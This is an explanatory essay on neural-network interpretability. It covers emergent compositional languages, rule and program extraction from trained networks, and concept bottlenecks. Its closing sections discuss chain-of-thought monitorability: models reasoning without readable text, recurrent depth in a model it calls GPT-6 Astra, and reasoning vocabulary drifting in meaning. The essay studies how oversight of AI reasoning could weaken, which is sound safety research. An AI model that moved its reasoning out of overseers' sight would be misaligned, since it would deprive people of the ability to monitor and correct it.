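(32/64) × (31/63) × … × (25/57) ≈ 0.0024

The same is true of each of the 16 words, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 16 × 0.0024, or about 4%. The learner therefore has at least a 96% chance of having met every word and being able to name all 64 pictures. Even a learner who hears only 16 names could name about 84% of the pictures on average, compared with 25% for unrelated names. This assumes the learner notices that the names have parts.

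In iterated learning, each learner picks up a language from examples produced by an earlier learner. Linguists call the limit on the number of examples a bottleneck. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews computer simulations of this process that began with random names. Languages with reusable parts emerged with several very different kinds of simulated learner. Up to a point, they emerged faster when each learner saw fewer examples.

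### Experiments with people

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked students to learn an "alien" language for 27 pictures of moving shapes, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The names began as random strings of syllables. Each student studied 14 of the pictures with their names, then named all 27. Those answers became the language taught to the next student, in four chains of ten students each.

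The languages became much easier to learn, mainly because they lost words. After ten generations, only two to five of the original 27 words remained in each chain. In one chain, *tuge* meant anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had different names depending on their shape. Students could name pictures they had never studied because the categories were regular, but the language no longer distinguished most of the pictures.

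In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues removed ambiguity from what each new student studied. If several pictures had the same name, the student saw that name with only one of them. The students did not know about this, and their task was otherwise the same. This time 12 to 23 names remained in each chain. In one chain, the names had separate parts for colour, shape and movement, with one exception, the name for a bouncing red circle.

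Removing names by hand is artificial, but communication can have the same effect. Kirby describes later experiments in which pairs of people learned names for 12 patterned shapes, then played a game where one player had to use the names to tell the other which shape to pick.

| Conditions | Typical result |
|---|---|
| New learners, no communication | A few words, each covering many pictures |
| Communication between the same two people | A separate, unrelated name for each picture |
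| New learners and communication | Names made of reusable parts |

*Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015) describes the last result as a trade-off between learning, which favours simple languages, and communication, which favours expressive ones.

Two findings suggest that the participants, who already spoke languages with reusable parts, were not just copying a familiar pattern. The same kind of students produced ambiguous words in one experiment and names built from reusable parts in the other. Simulated learners with no first language, only a general preference for simplicity, also produced the three results in the table.

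### Experiments with neural networks

In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019), one network sent another a message identifying which of five coloured shapes to choose. There were 32 possible objects, and each message had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight. Li and Bowling tested a language with one symbol for each colour and one for each shape. New listener networks learned it much faster than scrambled versions of it.

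Li and Bowling then let a speaker develop its own language in training. In some runs the speaker kept the same listener throughout, while in others an untrained listener took over every 6,000 steps, for a total of 50 listeners. Communication succeeded about 97% of the time in both cases. They measured structure by how closely the similarity of two messages matched the similarity of the objects they stood for. A perfectly regular language scores 1, and the scrambled languages averaged 0.13. Over 1,000 runs, the average score rose to 0.59 with new listeners and fell to 0.51 with the same one. The languages developed with new listeners were also easier to teach.

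A score of 0.59 is still far from a fully regular language, and adding listeners did not raise it. When Li and Bowling replaced ten listeners one at a time, the score stayed at about 0.56. It reached 0.59 again only when they replaced all ten at once, which suggests that abrupt changes matter more than variety.

Other results with neural networks are mixed. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023) reports that deep networks, like people, benefit from languages with compositional structure. But *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) found that passing a language between networks made it only modestly more regular, without the clear structure that emerged in earlier simulations with symbolic learners.

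### Why depth matters

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when this process should succeed. The networks it studies are simpler than ordinary ones because the units only add up weighted inputs, with no thresholds. Such a network learns a language as a set of patterns, each linking some meanings to some signals with a certain strength. Each generation trains for a limited time on the previous generation's outputs.

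In a shallow network, which connects inputs directly to outputs, a pattern of strength *s* reaches about

s(1 − e⁻ᵗ)

after training time *t*, if the inputs vary equally along every pattern. With one hidden layer and a starting strength of 0.001, it reaches

s / (1 + (1000s − 1)e⁻²ˢᵗ)

The important difference is the *s* in the exponent, which means that a deep network learns strong patterns faster than weak ones. Take two patterns with strengths of 2 and 0.5, and stop every generation at *t* = 4:

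| Network | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | 2 | 0.5 |
| Shallow, after one generation | 1.96 | 0.49 |
| Shallow, after two generations | 1.93 | 0.48 |
| Deep, after one generation | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Deep, after two generations | 2.00 | 0.001 |

With every generation, the shallow network loses 2% of each pattern, so the whole language slowly disappears. The deep network keeps the strong pattern but loses the weak one, which becomes harder to learn each time.

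This favours reusable parts because every red object is evidence for the word "red", but only one object is evidence for a unique name. Jarvis and colleagues showed that the strongest pattern in a broad family of artificial languages is always the one linking shared features to the words for them. They also proved that stopping learning early in a single generation does not always separate this pattern from weaker ones, because a weak pattern may start to grow before the strong one is complete. Separating them may take several generations.

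Their model leaves out important parts of the original argument. Its learners see every meaning paired with its signal, and they are limited by training time rather than by a lack of examples. The model cannot invent new words, so the regular structure has to be present from the start. Iterated learning also does not stop a network from relying on features unique to one object, although this reliance declines as the number of shared features grows. This decline fits Li and Webb's finding that networks trained on more varied words were more likely to form a reusable variable for the pattern in a puzzle.

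### Does anything pass between generations inside a large network?

A language model normally has one long training run, and no new learners have to reconstruct its activations from a sample. Developers do train models on text that earlier models wrote, and Jarvis and colleagues' result suggests that regular structure could survive this process. But such training passes on text, not activations, so the new model can represent the text differently.

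The closest parallel inside a single network is that each layer has to keep adjusting to changes in the others. But these changes are usually gradual, and the layers have trained together for a long time. This resembles the runs in Li and Bowling's experiments where the speaker and listener stayed together and structure declined. The transmission argument is therefore only weak reason to expect a teachable language to form unprompted in a large model's activations.

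Researchers can deliberately add the missing pressure for an internal language to be easy to learn. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) divides a network into a main part that produces a representation and a smaller part that uses it for a task. The method makes the representation more like a set of discrete symbols, and repeatedly resets and relearns it. The aim is to make the network generalise better to new combinations, not to help people read it.

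Generalisation may require some regularity even without a sequence of learners. A network that has to recognise unfamiliar combinations of familiar properties benefits from representing each property separately. In image models such as CLIP and DINO, the internal vectors split partly into one component per concept. The more fully they split, the better the models handle unseen combinations.

### Shorter descriptions

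Reusable concepts also save space. In the example of coloured shapes, 64 unrelated names of six letters each would take 384 letters. Sixteen reusable words of three letters each would take 48, plus a short rule about their order. Adding a property with eight possible values would raise the number of unrelated names to 512 but add only eight reusable words. Invented predicates shorten logic programs in the same way. If learning favours short descriptions, it should favour reusable concepts.

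Some evidence for this preference comes from tasks without communication. Kirby describes an experiment in which each person copied a drawing made by the previous one. When people had to draw from memory, the pictures became simpler over the generations, and their scans compressed to smaller files. This did not happen when the original stayed in view. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, had people recall sequences without using them to communicate. As the sequences passed from person to person, they came to be built from reusable elements, as sentences are.

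The shortest language uses one word for everything, so compression leads to useful concepts only if something else requires the system to make distinctions. In a neural network, the training task does this, because a network that represents every input the same way cannot predict the right outputs.

It is less clear that training a large network favours short descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B does reuse a small set of units for several kinds of addition. In Li and Webb's puzzle, a small transformer formed a reusable variable under conditions in which a much larger one at first did not. One would expect this if a shortage of space forces a network to reuse its parts. But large networks have plenty of space. The experiments with skipped layers show that they can lose some middle layers without much harm, so they are hardly minimal descriptions. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* suggests that randomly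 switching off units during training may add to this redundancy in GPT-2.

Strong compression could also make a system harder to read. In the shortest possible program for a task, each piece might serve several purposes, so nobody could change one function without redesigning the rest. Superposition also saves space, but it makes unrelated concepts share the same units, which makes those units harder to interpret. Compression helps a reader when it produces concepts that each have one meaning and many uses.

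Ordinary training does not distinguish between these outcomes, because it rewards correct outputs and does not penalise designs that are hard to understand. Even if a more readable design would work better, training may never reach it, because the intermediate versions may perform worse. Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist, doubts that trained networks generally have an explainable design at all. Supporters of the three arguments can reply that training need not reward readability directly if regular codes are easier to learn or generalise better. That reply applies only to regularity that helps the network, which may not include everything a human reader wants.

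### A regular language may not use human concepts

Iterated learning tends to amplify the preferences of the learners. In mathematical models that Kirby reviews, even a weak preference can determine which languages survive. For example, in the first alien-language experiment, all four chains of human learners eventually stopped distinguishing colours, which is consistent with other evidence that people expect words to refer to shapes. One student concluded that "color is not important to these aliens". If an image classifier recognises sweaters by their fine texture, iterated learning might preserve a word for that texture and lose the one for shape.

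The essay *Progressing on Open-Ended Interpretability through Programming Language and User Interface Design* makes a similar objection. Human language developed under particular constraints that may not apply to machines, and there are many other possible forms of communication. The essay also argues that most programs that work would look like gibberish to a person, so a machine that writes code has no particular reason to write it the way people do. It proposes designing programming languages that machines can use and people can read.

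Jarvis and colleagues' deep networks show that a language can be highly regular and still mix its parts. By the end of the process, the signals depended on only as many independent patterns as there were useful features. The part of each signal that had once been a unique name became a mixture of values shared by pairs of objects. This mixture did not make the language harder for a network to learn, because it followed from the same few patterns. But a person looking at one number in a signal would have more trouble saying what it stood for.

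An unfamiliar convention can still be taught. For example, Gemma answers briefly when asked for "a lack answer". To learn such a convention, people need the term to have the same effect each time, and someone has to find out what that effect is.

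## Can a trained network be rewritten as rules or a program?

People could translate a trained network into a form they already know how to read, such as if-then rules or Python, instead of learning to interpret its internal representations. Some researchers who try this want rules that give the same answers as the network, while others want to recover the computation that produces those answers.

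Even the two-input network that outputs 1 when its inputs differ shows why these are separate aims. It adds the inputs, and its hidden unit subtracts 2 if both are 1. A short decision tree gives the same answers:

- If the first input is 0, output the second input.
- If the first input is 1, output the opposite of the second input.

The tree is right in all four cases, but it describes a different process, because the network never checks one input before the other. The two can therefore give different outputs for unplanned inputs. If both inputs are 0.7, a tree that rounds them to 1 outputs 0. The network's sum is 1.4, below the hidden unit's threshold of 1.5 but above the output unit's threshold of 0.5, so the network outputs 1. The tree also has no part that corresponds to the hidden unit, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of switching that unit off.

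Networks can perform the same task using different algorithms. Liao (2024), in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, generated small networks that all estimate the sum of the absolute values of 16 numbers, and found three different algorithms among them. Rules fitted to the networks' answers would not have revealed this difference.

### Rules that imitate a network

To fit rules to a network, a researcher runs many inputs through it, records its answers, and trains a rule learner on the inputs, treating the network's answers as correct labels. In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton did this with a "soft" decision tree, in which each test sends an input partly down both branches.

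Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, evolve the rules instead. They trained networks with two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, on medical data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Their method keeps a population of 100 rule sets and improves it over 200 generations:

- It scores each rule set by how often it gives the network's answer.
- It combines rules from the better sets.
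- It makes random changes, such as moving a threshold or deleting a condition.

Each rule votes for a diagnosis when all its conditions hold, and a default answer covers the remaining cases. When the only goal was to match the network, the rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the data. They averaged between 1.5 and 14 when the method also rewarded brevity.

The table shows the accuracy of the shorter rule sets. The networks had trained only on typical patients, the 90% whose measurements were all near the middle of the range.

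| Data | Typical patients: network | Typical patients: rules | Unusual patients: network | Unusual patients: rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% | 6.5 |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 13.9 |

These scores compare the rules with the real diagnoses. Kodavanti and colleagues don't report how often the rules agree with the network, but the table puts an upper limit on it. If the rules correctly diagnose 83.1% of the unusual heart patients and the network 74.4%, they must disagree on at least 8.7% of them. The highest such minimum was 16.6%, for a breast cancer network trained on only the middle 80% of patients.

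Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that short rules do better than the network on unusual patients because they are too short to capture accidental details of the training data. Their better performance is a good reason to use the rules in place of the network. But it also makes them a poor guide to the network, since they don't reproduce many of its mistakes on unusual patients, which an auditor would most want to know about.

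In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers evolved rules to match the network on randomly generated inputs, as someone without the original data would have to. In one breast cancer test, accuracy on typical patients fell from 93.8% to 88.3%, probably because the network behaves badly where it had little training data and the rules reproduced this.

Other systems fit rules to features inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes NeSyFOLD, which records which pattern detectors in an image classifier's last convolutional layer are active for each picture, and learns rules from these records. NeSyFOLD then names each detector after the labelled objects that best match the image regions where it is active. One resulting rule is that a picture shows a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink.

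A related system, NeSyViT, extracts rules from vision transformers by adding a new layer of on-off concepts. One of its rules is that a picture shows a bathroom if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. On its own, this rule would also label a picture of a garden as a bathroom. It can work only if the pictures come from a few kinds of room, or if earlier rules have already dealt with the other kinds.

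NeSyFOLD has handled VGG16, which has about 138 million weights. It can do so because it doesn't explain how the network computes the features in its rules.

### Exact trees and their size

Researchers can convert a network of ReLU units into a decision tree that gives the same output for every input. Once you know which units are on (those ReLU has not set to zero), the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear formula. The tree's tests determine which units are on, and each leaf holds the formula for one combination of these units.

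Suppose a network has two hidden units, ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x + y − 1), and outputs the first minus twice the second. Its tree has three leaves:

- If x + y is 0 or less, both units are off and the output is 0.
- If x + y is above 0 but no more than 1, only the first unit is on and the output is x + y.
- If x + y is above 1, both units are on and the output is 2 − x − y.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree, but describes finding and storing all the regions as a challenge. *M* units have 2ᴹ possible on/off combinations, and *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that *M* units can be enough to encode a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. The networks in the NeuroRule experiments had 48 hidden units, so their trees could have up to 2⁴⁸ leaves, or about 281 trillion.

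The actual number is often much smaller, because many combinations cannot occur. In the example above, the second unit is never on without the first. A single layer of 48 units with only two inputs can divide the plane into at most 1,177 regions, but this limit rises steeply with the number of inputs.

Even one path through the tree may be hard to read. Each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, so it has no simple meaning like "the patient is over 60". A path could include 48 such tests, and following it would be about as much work as running the network by hand.

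### From a network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to recover short programs automatically. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a vector of numbers, the hidden state, as their memory. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest network that solves the task with 100% accuracy on test data.
2. Simplify it by changing the axes of the hidden state, and round weights that are almost whole numbers.
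3. Look for separate values in the hidden state. If it takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, these are 0.2 plus 1.5 times the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. List how each state and output follows from the previous state and the new item, and find a short formula that fits the list.

Michaud and colleagues turned a network that had learned to add binary numbers into a program. The network's hidden states formed four tight clusters, which their method converted to the four combinations of two bits, the digit to output and the digit to carry. The resulting program adds from right to left with a carry, as children learn to do at school. Michaud and colleagues proved that it adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof applies to the network only where the network and the program agree, and the researchers tested that agreement on a finite set of examples.

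The second step, simplification, can determine whether anyone can read the result. For a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers, the simplified program stores five numbers and adds them up. Without simplification, the method produced a program with starting values such as 198 and 483, and steps such as "the new *d* is 472 − b + e − x", where *x* is the latest number. This program is also exact, because it stores the same information in mixed form, but a reader would struggle to see what it does.

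The method succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. The networks had learned all 62 perfectly, so every failure was a failure of conversion. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes:

- **Noise.** Some networks were close to having separate states, but a few entries in the list of transitions were wrong, so no formula fitted all of them. A person might still have guessed the formula.
- **Continuous values.** Some networks stored information in quantities that vary smoothly. This defeated the method on tasks such as finding the most common number so far.

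Small changes to a task could also affect whether the method worked. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. The networks were tiny. The hidden state was a single number for 16 tasks, and the largest hidden state had 81 numbers.

### Networks built for translation

Conversion is easier if researchers design the network for it. *Deep Distilling* (Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin, 2021) introduced a way to convert specially designed "essence neural networks" into code. Lin's *Distilling generalizable rules from data using Essence Neural Networks* describes the code as equivalent to the network but usually orders of magnitude more compact, because it can use loops and intermediate variables.

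Deep distilling was tested on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. Each cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours, which gives 2⁹ = 512 cases. A short rule covers them all. A cell will be alive if it has three living neighbours, or if it is alive now and has two. People already knew this rule, so they could check the code that deep distilling produced against it. But the method relies on a specially designed network, so it cannot translate an ordinary network that has already been trained.

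Even networks designed to be translated into rules can produce misleading ones. In *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose units behave roughly like AND and OR. One unit had five true-or-false inputs with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The usual translation keeps only the sign of each weight, which gives the rule "not 1, not 2, not 3, 4 and not 5". The unit actually turns on whenever inputs 1 and 5 are false and at least two of the conditions "not 2", "not 3" and "4" hold. Four of the 32 possible inputs turn it on, and the rule covers only one of them. Baugh and colleagues needed three rules to match the unit exactly.

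### Decompiling transformers

RASP is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Weiss and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and Lindner and colleagues later wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) goes in the opposite direction, from transformers trained in the ordinary way to RASP programs.

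The method first translates the whole transformer into its own version of the language. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each step in which the transformer rescales its vectors. But every path through the layers becomes a separate variable, so the program grows exponentially with depth. For finding the most common character in a text, a one-layer model became 56 lines and a four-layer model became 16,201,616 lines.

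Huang and colleagues then remove parts of the program that have little effect on the output and, where they can, replace tables of numbers with simple operations such as "the same token" or "the previous position". This reduces both models to the same kind of three-line program, which measures how often each character has appeared and uses these frequencies as the scores for the answer.

Another model had to predict which brackets could come next in a text with at most four levels of nesting. Its four-line program calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the text so far. It allows another opening bracket while the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the share of start markers. Since a text has one start marker, this amounts to counting up to four unclosed brackets. However, the line count understates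 how much a reader has to take in, because one line is still a small neural network, which Huang and colleagues interpreted by looking at its outputs for sample inputs.

They counted a conversion as successful if the program gave the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended on whether the model, trained on texts of up to about 50 tokens, could also handle texts of up to 150:

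| Tasks | Model handled longer texts | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 converted | 0 of 3 converted |
| Artificial languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 converted | 0 of 3 converted |

A search for a small program that matches a model's answers might find a program the model does not use, as happened with some circuits in sparse models. The failures in the last column are somewhat reassuring because they show that the search cannot find a short program for every model. But a 90% match still allows the program to disagree with the model on one input in ten, and different pruning settings can produce different programs.

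### Are these separate problems?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* treats rule extraction and the study of mechanisms as complementary. Researchers who extract rules often want to know whether a compact set of rules can summarise what a network does, while those who study mechanisms want to know which algorithm the network runs.

Extracted rules can be used to replace a network or to explain it. If a hospital replaced its network with the NeuroRule rules, doctors could read the system that makes the decisions, and how the network had worked would no longer matter. If the hospital kept the network and used the rules to explain it, it would need to know how faithful the rules were to the network. The heart disease rules would give a different answer from the network for at least 8.7% of unusual patients.

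The distinction is less clear for decompiled transformers. Huang and colleagues build symbolic programs from the network's own parts and test what happens when they remove those parts. Rules can therefore describe a network's mechanism if researchers derive them from that mechanism.

Rewriting a trained network as a program has so far worked only at a small scale. The transformers that Huang and colleagues studied had at most four layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers, while Llama3-70B has 80 layers. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training data is so varied, but they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks. One candidate is the program they recovered for copying text, which finds the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it.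 Researchers have found attention heads that do the same in real language models.

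## Can a system be made to work through steps in human words?

Designers can make part of a network's computation pass through words that people already know, instead of translating the network after training. Image classifiers can do this with a "concept bottleneck", a layer of named concepts between the picture and the answer. Language models can do it by writing out their reasoning before they answer.

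### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model splits a decision into two steps:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here *x* is the input, such as a photograph, and *g* is a neural network that gives a score to each concept on a list. The function *f*, often just a weighted sum, computes the answer *y* from these scores and nothing else. In an example from MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), a model picks out "yellow legs" and "blue wings" before it identifies a barn swallow. (Real barn swallows have dark legs, but that doesn't matter here.)

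Because *f* receives only the scores, a person can correct one of them and work out what will happen. Suppose *f* compares two birds:

- barn swallow: 2 × blue wings + yellow legs
- greater yellowlegs, a grey-brown wading bird: 2 × yellow legs − blue wings

In a photograph of a barn swallow in shadow, *g* gives yellow legs 0.9 and blue wings 0.2. The totals are 1.3 for the swallow and 1.6 for the yellowlegs, so the model gives the wrong answer. A birdwatcher who can see that the wings are blue changes 0.2 to 1. The totals become 2.9 and 0.8, and the answer changes to "barn swallow". This is a causal intervention like Li and Webb's swap, but nobody had to search the network for the right place to make it.

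Only the second step can be followed in human words. The first step is still an ordinary network, and the scores do not show how it got from pixels to "blue wings".

### When a score means more than its name

A correction works as expected only if each score carries just the information its name describes. Scores often carry extra information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose *g* usually gives "blue wings" a score of 0.95 for barn swallows and 0.85 for blue jays. A reader would take both scores to mean that the wings are blue, but *f* can use the difference to tell the species apart. If the birdwatcher raised a jay's score to 1, the correction would be accurate but would push the model towards "barn swallow".

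High accuracy therefore does not show that the names are right. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues in which bottlenecks were about as accurate with random words in place of the concepts. A common sign of a leaky model, they add, is that the few most important concepts contribute much less to the answer than all the others combined, so an explanation that lists only those few omits most of the reason.

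One remedy is to allow only yes or no, which would turn both 0.95 and 0.85 into 1. Javar and Wakabayashi did this in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Emergent Communication Framework for Explainable AI*, using a network that invents its own yes-or-no concepts and passes them to a simple classifier that sorts cats into four breeds. After each of five rounds of training, they looked for the invented concept that best matched a human description, such as "slender body". From then on, they replaced the network's value for that concept with a person's annotation. If the network sent 1 for "long whiskers" but the cat didn't have them, the classifier received 0.

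Test accuracy rose from 75% after the first round to 100% after the last, with some drops in between, on a test set of only about 40 pictures. An ordinary bottleneck averaged 71.5% with five randomly chosen human concepts and 99.5% with 15.

The matches between invented and human concepts are weak, however. At least 24 invented concepts and 26 descriptions make at least 624 pairs. The best pair in the first round had a p-value of 0.0045, and with that many pairs one would expect nearly three to do as well by chance. The concept matched to "no visible whiskers" seemed to respond mostly to one breed, the Russian Blue, including cats with whiskers. Most of the invented concepts never got a name. Yes-or-no values prevent a network from encoding information in small differences between scores, but a concept can still stand for something other than its label.

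### Taking the concepts from the network

A list of concepts written in advance can also be incomplete. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that a bottleneck may be less accurate than an ordinary network when the task depends strongly on concepts missing from the list. Language models can suggest more concepts, but some, such as "spicy" or "loud", are not visible in a picture.

De Santis and colleagues, at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, instead took the concepts from a classifier that had already learned the task:

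1. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts in the classifier's activations.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, compares ten pictures that activate a candidate with ten that don't, and writes a short name. It may not use the name of a class, such as a bird species.
3. The same model marks whether the concept is present in about 1,000 pictures.
4. A new layer, *g*, learns to predict these marks from the classifier's activations, and *f* learns to predict the class from *g*'s scores.

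De Santis and colleagues chose not to use the autoencoder's entries as the bottleneck, which would have been simpler and made the marking unnecessary, because a name is only a hypothesis about what an entry responds to. If GPT-4.1 calls an entry "striped wings" but the entry responds to any fine texture, the new layer still learns to detect striped wings, or at least what GPT-4.1 recognises as striped wings. The names are therefore more accurate for the new model, but the new model is a less certain guide to the old one, which may have relied on the texture.

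To limit leakage, the researchers restricted the model to five concepts per prediction. It was more accurate than earlier bottleneck models that used equally few concepts, on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions, but De Santis told MIT that ordinary black-box models are still more accurate. The restriction doesn't eliminate leakage, because each of the five scores can still vary by degrees. The team is considering adding more bottlenecks to block it.

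*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar method for the image model CLIP, in which a language model also rejects concepts that describe the background or other shortcuts. This makes sense if the bottleneck is going to replace the original classifier, but someone auditing the original would need the rejected concepts.

### Written reasoning as a working memory

A fixed list of concepts would be too narrow for a language model, which has to deal with almost any subject. But many language models now write a "chain of thought", a passage of reasoning, before answering. They produce text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought can affect what the model does afterwards. Because it also comes between the question and the answer, it is an internal representation in the sense used here.

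A model may have to write out its steps when a calculation is long. Llama3-70B has 80 layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the model can perform at most 80 layers' worth of sequential steps before it writes a token. That token then goes back in at the first layer, and the model can perform another 80 layers' worth. A thousand tokens of reasoning allow a chain of up to 80,000 steps, and some of the intermediate results have to pass through the text.

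However, written reasoning is not a true bottleneck. When the model produces its answer, it still has access to the original question, so the second equation becomes

y = f(x, c)

and the answer can bypass *c* entirely. Take the puzzle "dog cat cat, sun sky". A model might write "The second word repeats, so the pattern is ABB" and then answer "sky". To test whether the answer depends on that sentence, a researcher can change ABB to ABA and let the model continue. If it now answers "sun", it used the text. If it still answers "sky", the answer probably came from the puzzle itself. The researcher can also delete the sentence. Llama3-70B solves such puzzles without writing any reasoning, so in this case a written explanation could be correct, clear and unnecessary.

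Neither test is conclusive. A model that normally relies on its text may notice the false step and correct it, so its answer may look the same as if it had ignored the text. Deleting the text shows what a model can do without it, but the model might still use the text when it is available.

### How much can models do without writing?

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tried to measure how hard a problem has to be before a model needs to write out its reasoning. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions and made them answer immediately. They rated each question by how long a person takes to answer it, then found the length at which each model was right half the time. This was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They projected that it would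 reach about seven minutes by 2028. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, had found a doubling time of about six months. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning, which suggests that the text contributed to the models' answers.

A newer model seems to have passed that already. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. These figures cover only mathematics, so they are not directly comparable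 with Ward and colleagues' broader average. The institute had also cautioned about an earlier estimate for Astra, because the model might have seen some of the test material in training. Even so, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind the institute's post, that some of the changes are happening faster than they had anticipated.

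In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) trace models' ability to reason without writing largely to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They found that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately, reason better without writing. Some changes to a model's design also improved this ability. Because pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, the first finding is a problem for anyone who wants models to depend on readable text. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect written reasoning to become less informative as models grow more intelligent.

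### Reasoning in vectors

Developers can also design a model to do more of its reasoning in activations. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while the vector the model uses to make that choice contains thousands of numbers. A model that passed the vector itself back to its first layer could keep far more of its intermediate work, but people would have no words to read. AI researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese".

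A milder version is "recurrent depth", in which a model runs the same layers more than once before it writes the next token. In September 2026, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses this technique. The report alarmed some safety researchers, and the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* collects their arguments. Ryan Greenblatt was mainly concerned that developers could later increase the number of repetitions until a model did nearly all its reasoning where people couldn't read it. Another researcher replied that a little repetition is much like adding a few more layers.

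Both can be right, because the effect depends on the number of repetitions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth of a model with 80 layers would allow 160 steps in a row, far fewer than the 80,000 it could do by writing a thousand tokens. With a hundred repetitions, the same model could do 8,000 steps before writing a word.

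OpenAI says recurrent depth had little to do with the loss of readable reasoning in Astra and attributes it to the model's greater general ability. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions this because the drop was larger than the earlier trend would predict. People outside the company cannot determine the cause without more information about how Astra works. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described readable reasoning as a "fragile" opportunity for AI safety. Pachocki co-wrote that paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

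If models came to reason mainly in vectors, people would have to rely on probes, sparse autoencoders and other tools for reading activations. Those tools might struggle because many vectors in a long calculation done without words could resemble the hypothetical step counter, whose meaning depends on the procedure that uses it and not on any particular text.

### What keeps the text readable?

Language models begin by imitating human writing, so at first their words mean roughly what they mean to people. Later training changes this. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The words the model writes before its answer can then change meaning without penalty, as long as the model can still use them. The same model writes and reads this text, so no new learner has to pick up the language from a sample.

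*人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) summarises a podcast in which Bronson Schoen, who reads models' reasoning for the safety organisation Apollo Research, described such changes. Some words, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade", became far more frequent during training than they are in English. Schoen estimated that they had something close to their English meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to interpret. One model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and carried on with the calculation. "Craft" was easier to interpret because it often meant composing the final answer for the user. A reader could learn that convention, just as people can learn what "a lack answer" does to Gemma. But these are one expert's impressions rather than a controlled measurement, and an odd word can have no effect on the answer.

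Reinforcement learning does not always make reasoning less informative. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), monitorability can improve on its own when models train on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. One would expect this if hard problems force a model to write down steps that it cannot complete internally. That pressure weakens when a better model can do more of the steps without writing them down.

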